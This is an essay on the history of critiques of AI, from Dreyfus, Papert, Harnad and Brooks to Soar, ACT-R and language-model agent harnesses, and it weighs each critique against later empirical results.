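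4. So the attempt to give a machine common sense by writing it down will fail.

One of his examples is a baseball manager with a computer full of statistics. Late in a game, the manager replaces batter A with batter B, who hits a home run. The team's owner complains that B has the lower batting average. The manager answers that B does better in day games, and this was a day game. The owner answers that B does worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. More statistics won't end the dispute, because the manager and owner disagree about which statistics are relevant to this game.

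One objection to step 2 is that know-how might consist of rules that people follow without noticing. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, responded by describing how people acquire skills. A beginner at chess follows explicit rules about material and control of the centre. With experience, the player starts to notice features of the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side, and for a grandmaster a good move simply comes to mind. Edward Feigenbaum had argued that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to saying that everyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels now rides with invisible ones.

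The stages describe what expertise feels like but don't explain how it works. Seymour Papert had already criticized this weakness.

### Papert's budget of fallacies

Papert's 1968 draft MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, is very rude and often right. Papert said he did not care whether Dreyfus believed that machines would play chess. He objected that people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions, and ignored the quality of the reasoning.

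Papert objected first to evidence from introspection. He argued that an engineer can't learn how a machine must play chess from how the game feels to a person, and can learn little even about the brain that way. When Papert looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate cells of his retina. He also accused Dreyfus of taking the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Dreyfus wrote, for example, as though the only way to find an item in a long list were to check every entry. Papert also objected that Dreyfus never considered how much capacity a computer had, and wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Even if the computers of the 1960s were too weak for a task, one with a million times the capacity might not be.

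The point about introspection has held up. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by searching huge numbers of positions, which is nothing like how a move comes to a person's mind. The point about size has also held up, since neural networks became useful largely through more computation and data. Papert's first example was Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Papert called this a routine engineering question to which phenomenology was irrelevant. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table-tennis matches against people, beating all the beginners and a little over half of the intermediate players but losing to the advanced ones.

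But the programme Papert was defending did fail. He denied that symbolic AI was stagnating and said it only looked that way because the field was maturing. More capacity did not make hand-written common sense work, as Cyc showed over the following decades. So Dreyfus was right about the outcome, though some of his arguments were as poor as Papert said.

Whether Dreyfus was right about the cause is harder to settle. Cyc's general reasoner was too slow and its rules took too much labour to write, but neither problem shows that common sense is a skill. The success of neural networks is better evidence. Newell and Simon had defended symbolic AI partly on the ground that nobody had a specific rival account of intelligence. In 1986 the Dreyfus brothers could only suggest that the brain stores something like holograms of past situations, an idea Dreyfus later admitted was vague and implausible.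 Neural networks supplied a proper rival, because they learn from examples and generalise to new cases without written rules about the subject. Language models got their common sense this way, much as the brothers had supposed that a child learns about liquids and solids by playing with them for years.

Dreyfus also held a stronger thesis, that everyday life may have no underlying theory. His evidence in 1992 was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English from strings of seven letters and the correct sound of the middle one. Researchers trained it several times from different random weights and found no features of the text that its hidden units detected in every run. Later research gives this thesis less support. The survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural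 from a model's internal activity, which made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. A network can therefore learn, without being explicitly programmed, some of the structure that a grammarian would write down.

### The second target: neural networks

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the Dreyfus brothers' essay in Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), traces the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks back to the 1950s. The brothers thought symbolic AI had won by 1970 partly because Western philosophy since Plato had assumed that understanding anything means having a theory of it. They were glad to see Rosenblatt's neural network approach return, but they predicted trouble for it too and wrote that it might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

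Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus based their argument on generalisation, meaning what a network does with cases it was not trained on. Any set of examples fits more than one pattern. The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, if each number doubles, or with 7, if the steps grow by one. When a network's answer surprises its designer, the network may have failed to generalise, or it may have found a different pattern that fits the examples equally well. People mostly agree on which patterns are reasonable, and the brothers thought this was because people share a kind of brain and body, and a culture. A designer can build a network that can find only the sensible patterns for one task, but the designer has then judged what is sensible, and that judgment doesn't carry over to other tasks. The brothers concluded that, to generalise as people do, a network learning from its own experience would have to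 share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that can be injured.

Dreyfus's 1992 introduction illustrates the problem with a story about the American army, which supposedly trained a network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. It did very well until somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and those without came from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. (Nobody has found a record of the experiment, and it is probably a legend, but researchers have documented many real cases like it.)

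He also considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a signal that measures how well it is doing. He thought it a small step in the right direction and described a backgammon program that reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But he saw two obstacles. The first was that nobody can write a rule for how satisfying each possible action in a human life would be, whereas a game has an obvious score. The second was that a learner has to discover which features of a situation matter. Because a feature may matter only in combination with others, or only in certain situations, the statistics the learner would have to gather grow exponentially.

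This led to what he called a deep dilemma for all work in AI. A symbolic system needs somebody to write down everything that people understand just by being human, and a learning system has to be enough like a human being to learn what we learn. He thought it extremely unlikely that either condition could be met.

Most of the premises are sound. Examples do underdetermine the pattern, networks do sometimes learn the wrong one, and a useful machine does need roughly our sense of what is similar to what. The mistake is the last step, which infers that a machine must share our bodies to share our sense of similarity. People have written down an enormous number of judgements about what goes with what, what matters in a situation and what would be odd to do. A network that learns to predict this writing acquires much of the human way of generalising, a possibility that Dreyfus's dilemma leaves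 out.

Attention also avoids the exponential growth. A transformer uses the same learned weights to work out relevance from each text it is given, so it doesn't need a separate table of what is relevant in each kind of situation. Given a passage about a left-handed pitcher in a day game, it can combine the two facts even if it has never seen statistics on that combination.

Dreyfus claimed that intelligence needs a body, and a television programme on AI raised a possible counterexample that resembles a language model. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had described Madeleine, a woman who was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet had acquired common sense from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, a body that moves around in the world, and long practice in talking with people. He thought people might need bodily skill and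 imagination to get common sense even from books. Madeleine's case could not settle the question, because she had both the books and the body. Language models learned from text without a body, feelings or long practice in talking with people, and they acquired a great deal of common sense. They handle sentences such as Lenat's "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", which Dreyfus thought we understand by imagining how we would feel in Mary's place.

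A weaker version of his claim survives. He remarked that when a person chooses the training examples, the person supplies the intelligence and the network merely captures it. Something like this is true of language models. Their training text comes from people with bodies, and developers train them further on people's rankings of the models' answers. These rankings stand in for the sense of appropriateness that he thought could come only from needs and emotions. So human bodies may well have been necessary, even though the machine did not need one of its own.

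### The dictionary with no way out

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) defines a symbol system as one that manipulates tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes, and that people can interpret, as a whole, as being about something. Harnad argued that this interpretation is in the heads of the people who make it. The philosopher John Searle had already made this point with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching Chinese characters and produces replies that a Chinese speaker would accept. Since the man understands none of it, Searle concluded that a computer doing the same thing wouldn't either.

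Harnad's own example is a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone. Each string of characters you looked up would lead only to more strings, never to what any of them is about. This would be difficult but perhaps not impossible, because people decipher ancient scripts in a similar way, relying on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary, and that a purely symbolic machine is really in this position.

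His remedy was to build meaning up from the senses. The system would first form copies of what its sensors receive, such as the many shapes that horses cast on a retina, which would let it tell one horse from another. Next it would learn which features of those shapes separate horses from everything else. He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for this step. The name "horse" would then attach to the detector for those features. Once the system had "horse" and "stripes", somebody could teach it "zebra" in words alone, as a horse with stripes.

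He also suggested that the lack of grounding might be the reason symbolic AI had achieved so little. Brooks made the same connection in 2018 in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, where he called grounding the critical problem with symbolic AI and retold the dictionary story in Korean. He added that users do the grounding for many successful programs. A person who types words into a search engine and picks a result knows what the words refer to, so the program does not need to. Some people hoped neural networks would supply the missing connection, he wrote, but that was still a long way off.

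### What models learn about the world from words

If the dictionary argument applied fully to a model trained on text, the model would learn which words go with which and nothing about how the world is arranged. Several experiments have tested this prediction.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for geographic information inside Llama 2, a family of language models trained on text. They fed in the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and recorded the internal activity that each name produced. Using some of the names, they fitted a linear formula that turns this activity into a latitude and longitude, then tested it on the rest. For the largest model, the formula accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in position. It did worse on places in a country that they had left out of the fitting entirely, though still far better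 than chance, and much worse on sites within New York City.

The information about where places are has to come from the way people write. Writers tend to mention nearby towns together, and psychologists had shown before deep learning that this habit alone predicts distances between cities fairly well. Gurnee and Tegmark's result shows that the model contains something close to a map, but not that the model uses it, since the researchers supplied the true coordinates when they fitted the formula.

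Colour looks like a harder case, because nobody could guess from the word "red" what red looks like. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the distances between colour words inside text-trained models with the distances between the colours in a standard model of human colour vision. They placed each word in the colour-vision model using data on how people name 330 coloured chips. The two sets of distances matched significantly, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. So a text-only model can learn that orange is closer to red than to blue. The experiment doesn't test whether the model knows anything about how red looks.

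PIQA, a set of questions published by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues in 2020, tests everyday physics by giving a goal and two ways of reaching it. One question asks whether to apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick if you have no brush. People got about 95 per cent right and the best model of the time got 77 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Bisk and colleagues suspected that models did worse because people seldom write down such obvious things. By 2023 the best models trained on text scored about 85 per cent, so lacking a body did not explain a large part of the shortfall.

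To test whether a model *uses* what it has learned, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no description of the board, rules or discs. The model produced an illegal move about once in 10,000 tries. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, did nearly as well on those games. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. It was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. When they changed the activity so that the probe read a disc as belonging to the other player, the model's next moves became ones that were legal on the altered board. The model must therefore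 have been using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

Later results make that board look less tidy. Millière and Buckner report research suggesting that the Othello network uses a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that together give a reliable answer, rather than one consistent method. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in a transformer trained on directions for New York taxi journeys. Nearly all of its routes were valid, but when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets and forced detours, about a third of its routes failed. The map they reconstructed from its behaviour included streets that could not exist.

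The dictionary argument was wrong as a forecast. A system can learn a good deal about how the world is arranged from text alone, though its knowledge has gaps where writers leave things out and is sometimes disjointed. The forecast failed partly because a large body of text is much richer than a dictionary, since it records what people did with words on billions of occasions. The argument was also about tokens with arbitrary shapes, whereas a language model represents words as long lists of numbers. Similar words get similar lists, so the relations between the lists can mirror relations in the world. Harnad himself had denied that neural networks were symbol systems in his sense.

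### Does that count as grounding?

Many philosophers and linguists say that learning from text alone does not produce understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their messages. It can chat convincingly until one of them asks for help fighting off a bear with some sticks. It then has nothing useful to offer, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. The practical prediction has held up badly, since language models give sensible advice about bears. That does not refute the paper's other claim, that good advice would still not amount to understanding.

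Millière and Buckner set out three replies. The first is that what a word refers to depends on the word's history, not on what the speaker knows. According to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a person who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because their use of the word goes back through other speakers to the trees. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer in the same way. Kripke required a speaker to intend to use the word as others do, and it isn't clear that a model intends anything. Others reply that training takes the place of this intention, because it makes the model continue existing usage.

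A second reply is that a word's meaning lies in its links to other words. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meanings even though nobody can point to either, and text contains plenty of evidence about how people connect such concepts. But the best-known version of this theory also required links to perception and action, which weakens the reply.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give a third answer, based on the function of a model's internal states. They argue that training a model to predict the next word gives those states only the function of tracking words. But developers also train models on people's judgements of whether answers are accurate, which favours internal states that track the facts. Those states then have the function of representing the world, just as a frog's detector has the function of representing flies even when a bee sets it off. On this view,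 a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

The historical reply does not answer Harnad, because it would also let the words in a printed book refer to things, and a printed book is his example of meaning that depends on someone else's mind. The third reply is stronger because it gives the model's own states a function that they can perform badly. Harnad still argues that language models are ungrounded, though he thinks how well they do without grounding needs explaining. The two sides agree about what models do, so nothing a model does could settle the disagreement. The philosophical half of his argument is therefore in about the same position as in 1990, but it is no longer a reason to expect a text-trained system to fail.

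### Brooks and the order of construction

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that the symbolic tradition had split intelligence into modules for perception, reasoning and action, none of which does anything until they are all connected. He proposed building systems from complete behaviours instead, each joining sensors to motors. According to his physical grounding hypothesis, an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, so it needs sensors and actuators, and typed input and output "are no longer of interest". It also has little need for an internal model of its surroundings, because "the world is its own best model", always up to date and complete in every detail, provided that the robot senses it often enough. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he wrote that at simple levels of intelligence explicit models of the world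 just get in the way.

His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from the object that returned it, weakening with the square of the distance. The robot moved in the direction of the combined force, so it sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then moved away. The second layer prompted it to head in a random direction about every ten seconds. The third detected distant places and steered towards them. The lower layers stayed active beneath the higher ones, so Allen kept avoiding obstacles while it explored, without storing a map.

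Brooks based his argument for this order on evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that the ability to move about and sense a changing environment is the hard part, and that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple" once that ability exists. He rejected the rival reading, that symbols were the key invention and AI could start with them, because symbolic robots performed worse than his.

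Brooks's method succeeded in practical uses but did not lead to reasoning. By 2018 he could credit it with more than 20 million robots in people's homes, most of them vacuum cleaners, and with the control software in about two thirds of the world's video games. In the 1990s his group began to build Cog, a robot with a humanlike torso, arms and head that was supposed to develop humanlike abilities by interacting with people, but it never came close to doing so.

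Systems with typed text as input and output reached language and reasoning first, so Brooks was wrong about the order. The time evolution took to produce an ability may show how hard it was for evolution to find, but it doesn't show that engineers must build that ability first, particularly when they can train a machine on human writing. The rival interpretation he dismissed is closer to what happened, although machines had to learn the symbols from text instead of being programmed with them. Even in robotics, his advice to do without a model of the world holds only for fairly simple machines. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, carry detailed maps that the company makes in advance.

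### Robots that learn, and Moravec's paradox

Some recent robots learn in the reverse of the order Brooks proposed. RT-2, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, started as a network trained on images and text from the web. The developers then trained it on recordings of robots at work, with arm movements written as strings of numbers so that the network could output them like words. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a plastic dinosaur. In tests on objects and situations that were not in the robot recordings, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, which had learned from robot data alone.

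RT-2 did not learn new movements from the web. It could apply a familiar grasp to an unfamiliar object, but its physical skills remained those in the robot recordings. This supports the claim that machines need bodies for physical skills, but not for concepts. A network can learn what a dinosaur is without a body, but RT-2 learned how to pick up a toy one only from recordings of robots picking things up.

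In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. Its training data included about 400 hours from such robots working in roughly 100 homes, along with a larger mixture of data from other robots and the web. It could put dishes in a sink or make a bed in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed on the first try. For fast movement, simulation can replace much of the physical experience. In 2023, a drone that had learned to fly mostly in simulation won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots.

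In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that companies hoping to train humanoid robots on videos of people working with their hands are collecting the wrong data. Videos don't record what the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand sense. He pointed to an experiment in which a person took a match from a box and lit it in a few seconds, but needed about four times as long with numbed fingertips. This claim is narrower than his 1990 one, since it concerns skill with the hands rather than intelligence in general. Physical Intelligence's robots have folded laundry using cameras and simple grippers, which is some evidence against the newer claim, though folding laundry is only a small part of what hands can do.

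The gap between reasoning and handling things is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He observed in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make a computer match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Much like Brooks, he explained that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought has had very little time to evolve.

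Only part of the observation still holds. Computers now recognise objects and transcribe speech about as well as people do, so perception is mostly no longer hard for machines, and running and flying are becoming easier. But even good robots are much worse at handling varied objects in cluttered places, reliably and for hours, than language models are at solving mathematics problems. A shortage of data may explain this better than evolution does. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that trains a large language model, and no comparable store of recorded robot movement exists. If lack of data is the cause, robots should keep improving as companies collect more recordings. Robots that learn from cameras alone will stay well short of human dexterity if Brooks is right, however much video they get.

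## What did critics get right about cognitive architectures?

The designers of cognitive architectures tried to build one reasoner that could do any task once somebody had given it the right knowledge, whereas Brooks built robots with no central reasoner. Critics in the 1990s objected that whoever supplied the knowledge was doing the hard part, and that a modeller could make such a system fit almost any result. The design appears to have returned, as engineers now add memories, planning loops and stored skills to language models, and some researchers describe the resulting systems in Soar's vocabulary.

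### How Soar chooses a pitch

Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, explain the system with a baseball pitcher called Joe Rookie, who has to decide what to throw to a left-handed batter. Soar keeps Joe's general knowledge in long-term memory as if-then rules. Working memory holds his present situation, such as his goal, the batter, the count and the weather. Soar then repeats a decision cycle:

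1. All the rules that match the situation fire at once. One suggests a curve ball. Another fires because the batter is left-handed, and suggests a fast ball. Once both suggestions are in working memory, they match a rule that ranks the curve ball higher.
2. When no more rules match, a fixed procedure weighs the suggestions and rankings and selects one operator, the curve ball.
3. Rules for the selected operator fire. They send the throw to Joe's arm and note in working memory that he has pitched.

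So a single rule only gives advice, and Soar waits for all the relevant advice before it decides.

Without the rule that ranks the pitches, Soar has two suggestions and no way to choose between them, so it reaches an impasse. It sets up a subgoal of breaking the tie and runs the same decision cycle on it. Joe tries to remember how each pitch has done before. Soar copies features of the present situation into the subgoal one at a time, in random order, until they match something in his memory. Once it has copied "left-handed" and "windy", a rule retrieves an earlier game in which a fast ball became a home run. Another rule then ranks the other pitch higher, so Joe throws the curve.

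Soar then learns a new rule through chunking. It traces back through the rules that fired in the subgoal to find which features of the original situation the answer depended on, and builds the new rule from those features. Here, the rule is to prefer the curve ball if the day is windy, the batter is left-handed and the choice is between these two pitches. The rule leaves out the batter's name because the reasoning never used it. The next time these conditions hold, Joe chooses the curve ball without deliberating. The new rule is only as good as the reasoning it replaces, which in this case relied on a single home run.

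Soar also reaches an impasse when no rule proposes an operator, or when it has selected an operator and no rule specifies how to carry it out. For example, a robot that decides to fetch something may have no rule for fetching. It then works out in a subgoal that it must find the object, go to it and pick it up.

John Anderson's ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture, has similar memories but a different purpose. Its designers mainly want to reproduce human behaviour, including slowness and error, while Soar's mainly want a capable agent. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) suggests that the most basic difference may be working memory. In ACT-R it is a fixed set of buffers, each holding one small bundle of facts, whereas Soar's has no size limit. ACT-R fires one rule at a time, chosen partly by a learned estimate of each rule's usefulness. Every stored fact has an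 activation, which rises with recent and frequent use, so an ACT-R model can forget. ACT-R has no impasses. It learns by merging two rules that fire in succession, and the merged rule takes over only after ACT-R has produced it many times, whereas Soar uses a new chunk immediately.

### Why Newell wanted one theory

Newell's reason for building Soar began as a complaint about psychology. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), a commentary on a set of papers he admired, he listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as how fast people search a memorised list, and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether thinking is serial or parallel. One finding about hearing different items in each ear had led to hundreds of papers in 18 years without an agreed explanation. He thought thirty more years of excellent work would add about a hundred phenomena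 and forty either-or questions, and only make the overall picture less clear.

One of Newell's remedies was a single program for many tasks, which became Soar, according to the psychology blog Mind Hacks (2015). His 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* presented Soar as an example of what a unified theory could look like. The argument for such a theory is that one mind produces all the phenomena, so the mechanisms that explain them must at least be compatible. If researchers each explain one phenomenon separately, their explanations may not fit together. Lehman and colleagues summarise the approach as behaviour = architecture × content, where the architecture is fixed and the content is everything the modeller or the system's own learning adds.

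Both of the main critiques concern the content.

### Who builds the representation?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argued that AI programs started work after the difficult part was over. One of their examples was BACON, a program Herbert Simon helped build, which rediscovered scientific laws by looking for combinations of numbers in the data that stay constant. Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. In units of Earth's distance and year, Mars has D = 1.52 and P = 1.88, and Jupiter has D = 5.20 and P = 11.86. Because D and P rise together, BACON tried D/P, which falls as D rises. It then multiplied D/P by D to get D²/P, which rises with D. Because D/P falls while D²/P rises, it multiplied them to get D³/P², which is about 1 for every planet.

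BACON's programmers gave it a table containing only D and P, the planets' distances from the sun and their orbital periods. Kepler had to work out, from years of observations of the night sky, that those were the quantities to compare. The critics made the same complaint about the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that finds analogies such as the one between an atom and the solar system. It matched the sun's attraction of a planet with a nucleus's attraction of an electron, but its programmers had already described both systems in parallel terms and left out nearly everything else.

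Chalmers and his co-authors argued that a separate module, built later, could not supply the descriptions even in principle, because the right description depends on what you want it for. Someone comparing DNA with a zipper thinks of two strands that separate, while someone comparing it with a computer program thinks of stored instructions. Perceiving a situation and reasoning about it therefore have to happen together.

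Neither program was a cognitive architecture, but the objection applies to Joe Rookie without much change. The modellers put the batter's handedness and the weather in his working memory because they knew these would matter, and they left out details such as the colour of the batter's socks. Chunking selected the two useful features from a short list the modellers had already written, and a chunk can only test features that the system already represents.

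In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) defended the Structure-Mapping Engine. They argued that matching two descriptions is one general process that works the same way in every subject, so it makes sense to study it separately from the process that builds the descriptions. Burns (1995), in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, a review of Hofstadter's work, noted a weakness in the critics' own program, Copycat. It solved letter puzzles such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?" by using many small pieces of code to build up descriptions as it went, but Burns pointed out that the designer had written those pieces in advance too.

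Deep learning has mostly vindicated the critics' diagnosis. AlexNet improved on earlier image recognisers largely because it learned its own features from the pixels instead of using features designed by engineers. A language model asked to compare DNA with a zipper and then with a program uses different facts each time, and no boundary inside the network separates describing from reasoning. But the missing descriptions came from a large network and a great deal of data, not from Copycat's approach.

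Soar's designers eventually conceded much of this. Soar's best language-using agent, Rosie, learns games from a human teacher and can learn what "captured" means in a particular game. But in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird writes that Rosie cannot learn new abstract concepts without close guidance, and that Soar has no built-in ability to learn perceptual categories.

### Can Soar be wrong about people?

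Newell also claimed that Soar was a theory of the human mind. In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, Cooper and Shallice (1995) called the Soar research impressive but found its method insecure and the theory poorly specified. They concluded that Soar failed close empirical testing as a unified theory. They compared Newell's project with the grand theories of the 1930s, when rival schools of psychology each claimed to explain all behaviour and had trouble settling anything by experiment.

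Part of their argument concerned irrelevant specification, the many details a programmer must settle to make a program run but that the theory doesn't specify. If the program's output matches human data, it is hard to tell whether the match is due to the theory or to those details. The split between architecture and content makes this worse, since a modeller whose program doesn't fit the data can change the content and leave the architecture alone. For example, if each decision takes about 50 milliseconds and people take 300 milliseconds over a task, a modeller can write a model that needs six decisions. If people had taken 400, the modeller could have written one that needs eight. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that they could have produced Joe's remembering in many other ways.

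Newell answered that one architecture has to serve for every task, so each added task should leave the modeller less freedom, until none is left. That has happened at least once. Laird reports that his group had to alter Soar to match closely how people learn procedures. The altered version learned a rule several times before using it, much as ACT-R does. The unaltered version's failure to fit counts against the claim that Soar can fit anything, and it supports Cooper and Shallice's verdict that Soar does badly when tested closely.

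Other successes are harder to interpret. The Remote Associates Test gives a person three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). One Soar model, using large ready-made databases of word associations, accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how difficult people find the problems. But it was the best of several models, and much of the fit may come from the word associations rather than the architecture.

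Deep learning cannot settle this dispute, because a system can be intelligent without thinking as people do.

### Forty years of agents

The complaint that cognitive architectures only solved toy problems was fair in 1987 but less fair ten years later. TacAir-Soar, built between 1992 and 1997, flew simulated aircraft for military training. It carried out every kind of American tactical air mission for fixed-wing aircraft, changed plans in flight and talked to other pilots in standard military language. Soar has also controlled more than 20 kinds of real robot, and some agents have run continuously for 30 days. Rosie, a Soar agent, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, often from a single lesson. ACT-R's best-known practical product is a family of tutoring programs for school mathematics, which compare a pupil's steps with rules for solving the problem.

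The complaint about hand-coded knowledge has held up better. TacAir-Soar, still the largest Soar system, has more than 8,000 rules, but they made it good only at flying missions. Many ACT-R models have extra modules built for one task. Soar's memories have held millions of items, and in some cases tens of millions, while staying fast enough for real-time use, so storage was not the limit. But nobody seems to have shown that either architecture gets better at tasks in general as its knowledge grows, as its designers needed it to and as language models later did.

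In 2022 Laird rated his own architecture, Soar, on 15 abilities that a general agent needs, most of them from a list Newell drew up in 1990. He gave it eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no" ratings, with the two "no" ratings for a sense of self and common sense. He cautioned that showing an ability on several tasks does not show that it is broad enough for every task, and that a harsher judge might change many of the "yes" ratings to "partial". After 40 years, he wrote, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing", above all the ability to grow from a starting stock of knowledge into a capable agent without close human help.

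He left open whether Soar lacked common sense because nobody had entered it or because the architecture could not use it. The formula behaviour = architecture × content makes that question very hard to answer, because more content might always have fixed the failure. Newell and Simon's phrase "of sufficient size" allowed a similar defence of symbolic AI, since any system that failed might have been too small.

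### Soar's parts around a language model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it asks for, and feeds back the results. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, described such programs in terms borrowed largely from Soar:

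| In Soar | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Text and variables that the program keeps between calls to the model |
| Episodic memory | Saved records of earlier attempts |
| Semantic memory | A store of facts that the program can search |
| Production rules | The model's weights, together with the agent's own code |
| Decision cycle | A loop in which the model proposes actions, sometimes rates them, and the program carries one out |

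Some agents also learn in ways that resemble Soar's. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, saves working code as skills and retrieves them later. Reflexion has a model review its failed attempts and store lessons such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen".

Sumers and colleagues argue that cognitive architectures lost favour because they worked only in domains that could be described in logical terms and because they needed many rules written in advance. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text and has learned something like those rules from the internet. It can be thought of as a production system in which the prompt is the "if" part and the "then" part is a continuation that the model picks by probability.

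Language agents resemble Soar less than the table suggests. Soar stops to think and learn when it detects an impasse, meaning it has no basis for a decision. A language model in that position usually just produces an answer, and most agents have no equivalent of an impasse. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* also covers agents with no long-term memory and agents that never rate their options, so it describes agents well but doesn't predict which will succeed. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls it the standard reference on agent memory but criticizes it for not giving facts and experiences different rules for updating or forgetting. Soar does treat them differently, recording every experience automatically but storing a fact only when the Soar agent does so deliberately.

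A few researchers have connected language models to Soar itself. In *CogRec* (2025), a product recommender, Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from plain-language descriptions. Both use the language model to supply the content that people used to write by hand, which the critics of 1992 said was the difficult part.

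### How much does the wrapping add?

Engineers call the program around the model a harness or scaffold. It contains the instructions, the tools the model can use, and a method for trimming the conversation when it gets too long. If the designers of cognitive architectures were right about structure, a better harness should greatly improve the same model's performance.

With older models it often did. On a set of real software bugs, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), GPT-4 fixed 2.7 per cent with an early harness and 28.3 per cent with a later one designed for the job. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects results that allow a comparison with the effect of changing the model:

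| What changed | What stayed the same | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | SWE-agent with tools | 49.0% to 73.2% |
| Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% to 76.8% |
| Harness: SWE-agent to Agentless | GPT-4o | 23.2% to 38.8% |
| Harness: three compared | Claude Opus 4 or 4.5 | 73.2% to 77.6% |

A better harness raised GPT-4o's score by nearly 16 points. The Opus models' scores span about four points, and part of that difference may come from comparing two versions of the model.

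Studies from 2026 mostly find the same thing for strong models, and also that the harness has a large effect on cost. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in three harnesses on investment-banking tasks. The choice of harness affected quality modestly, but running time and cost substantially. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models each attempted 642 programming tasks in three harnesses. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (pieces of text) per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* concludes that the harness mainly affects cost.

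*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) controls for chance better than most studies. It reran models with nothing changed and compared the difference between two harnesses with the difference between two identical runs. No harness led consistently. One fell 8 to 9 points behind with a particular small model, which coincided with answers being cut off at the length limit and the harness not continuing them. Differences of this kind come from implementation details and have little to do with theories of memory or planning.

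On the other side, there is strong evidence that harnesses can matter a great deal, even to a good model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on a small set of software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in SWE-agent and 34 per cent in a general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 per cent. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a pre-registered comparison that found differences of up to 28 points for the same model on general-assistant tasks. But the largest of these gaps are between a harness built for software and one that wasn't, so they show how much a poor fit can hurt performance, not that a richer architecture adds ability.

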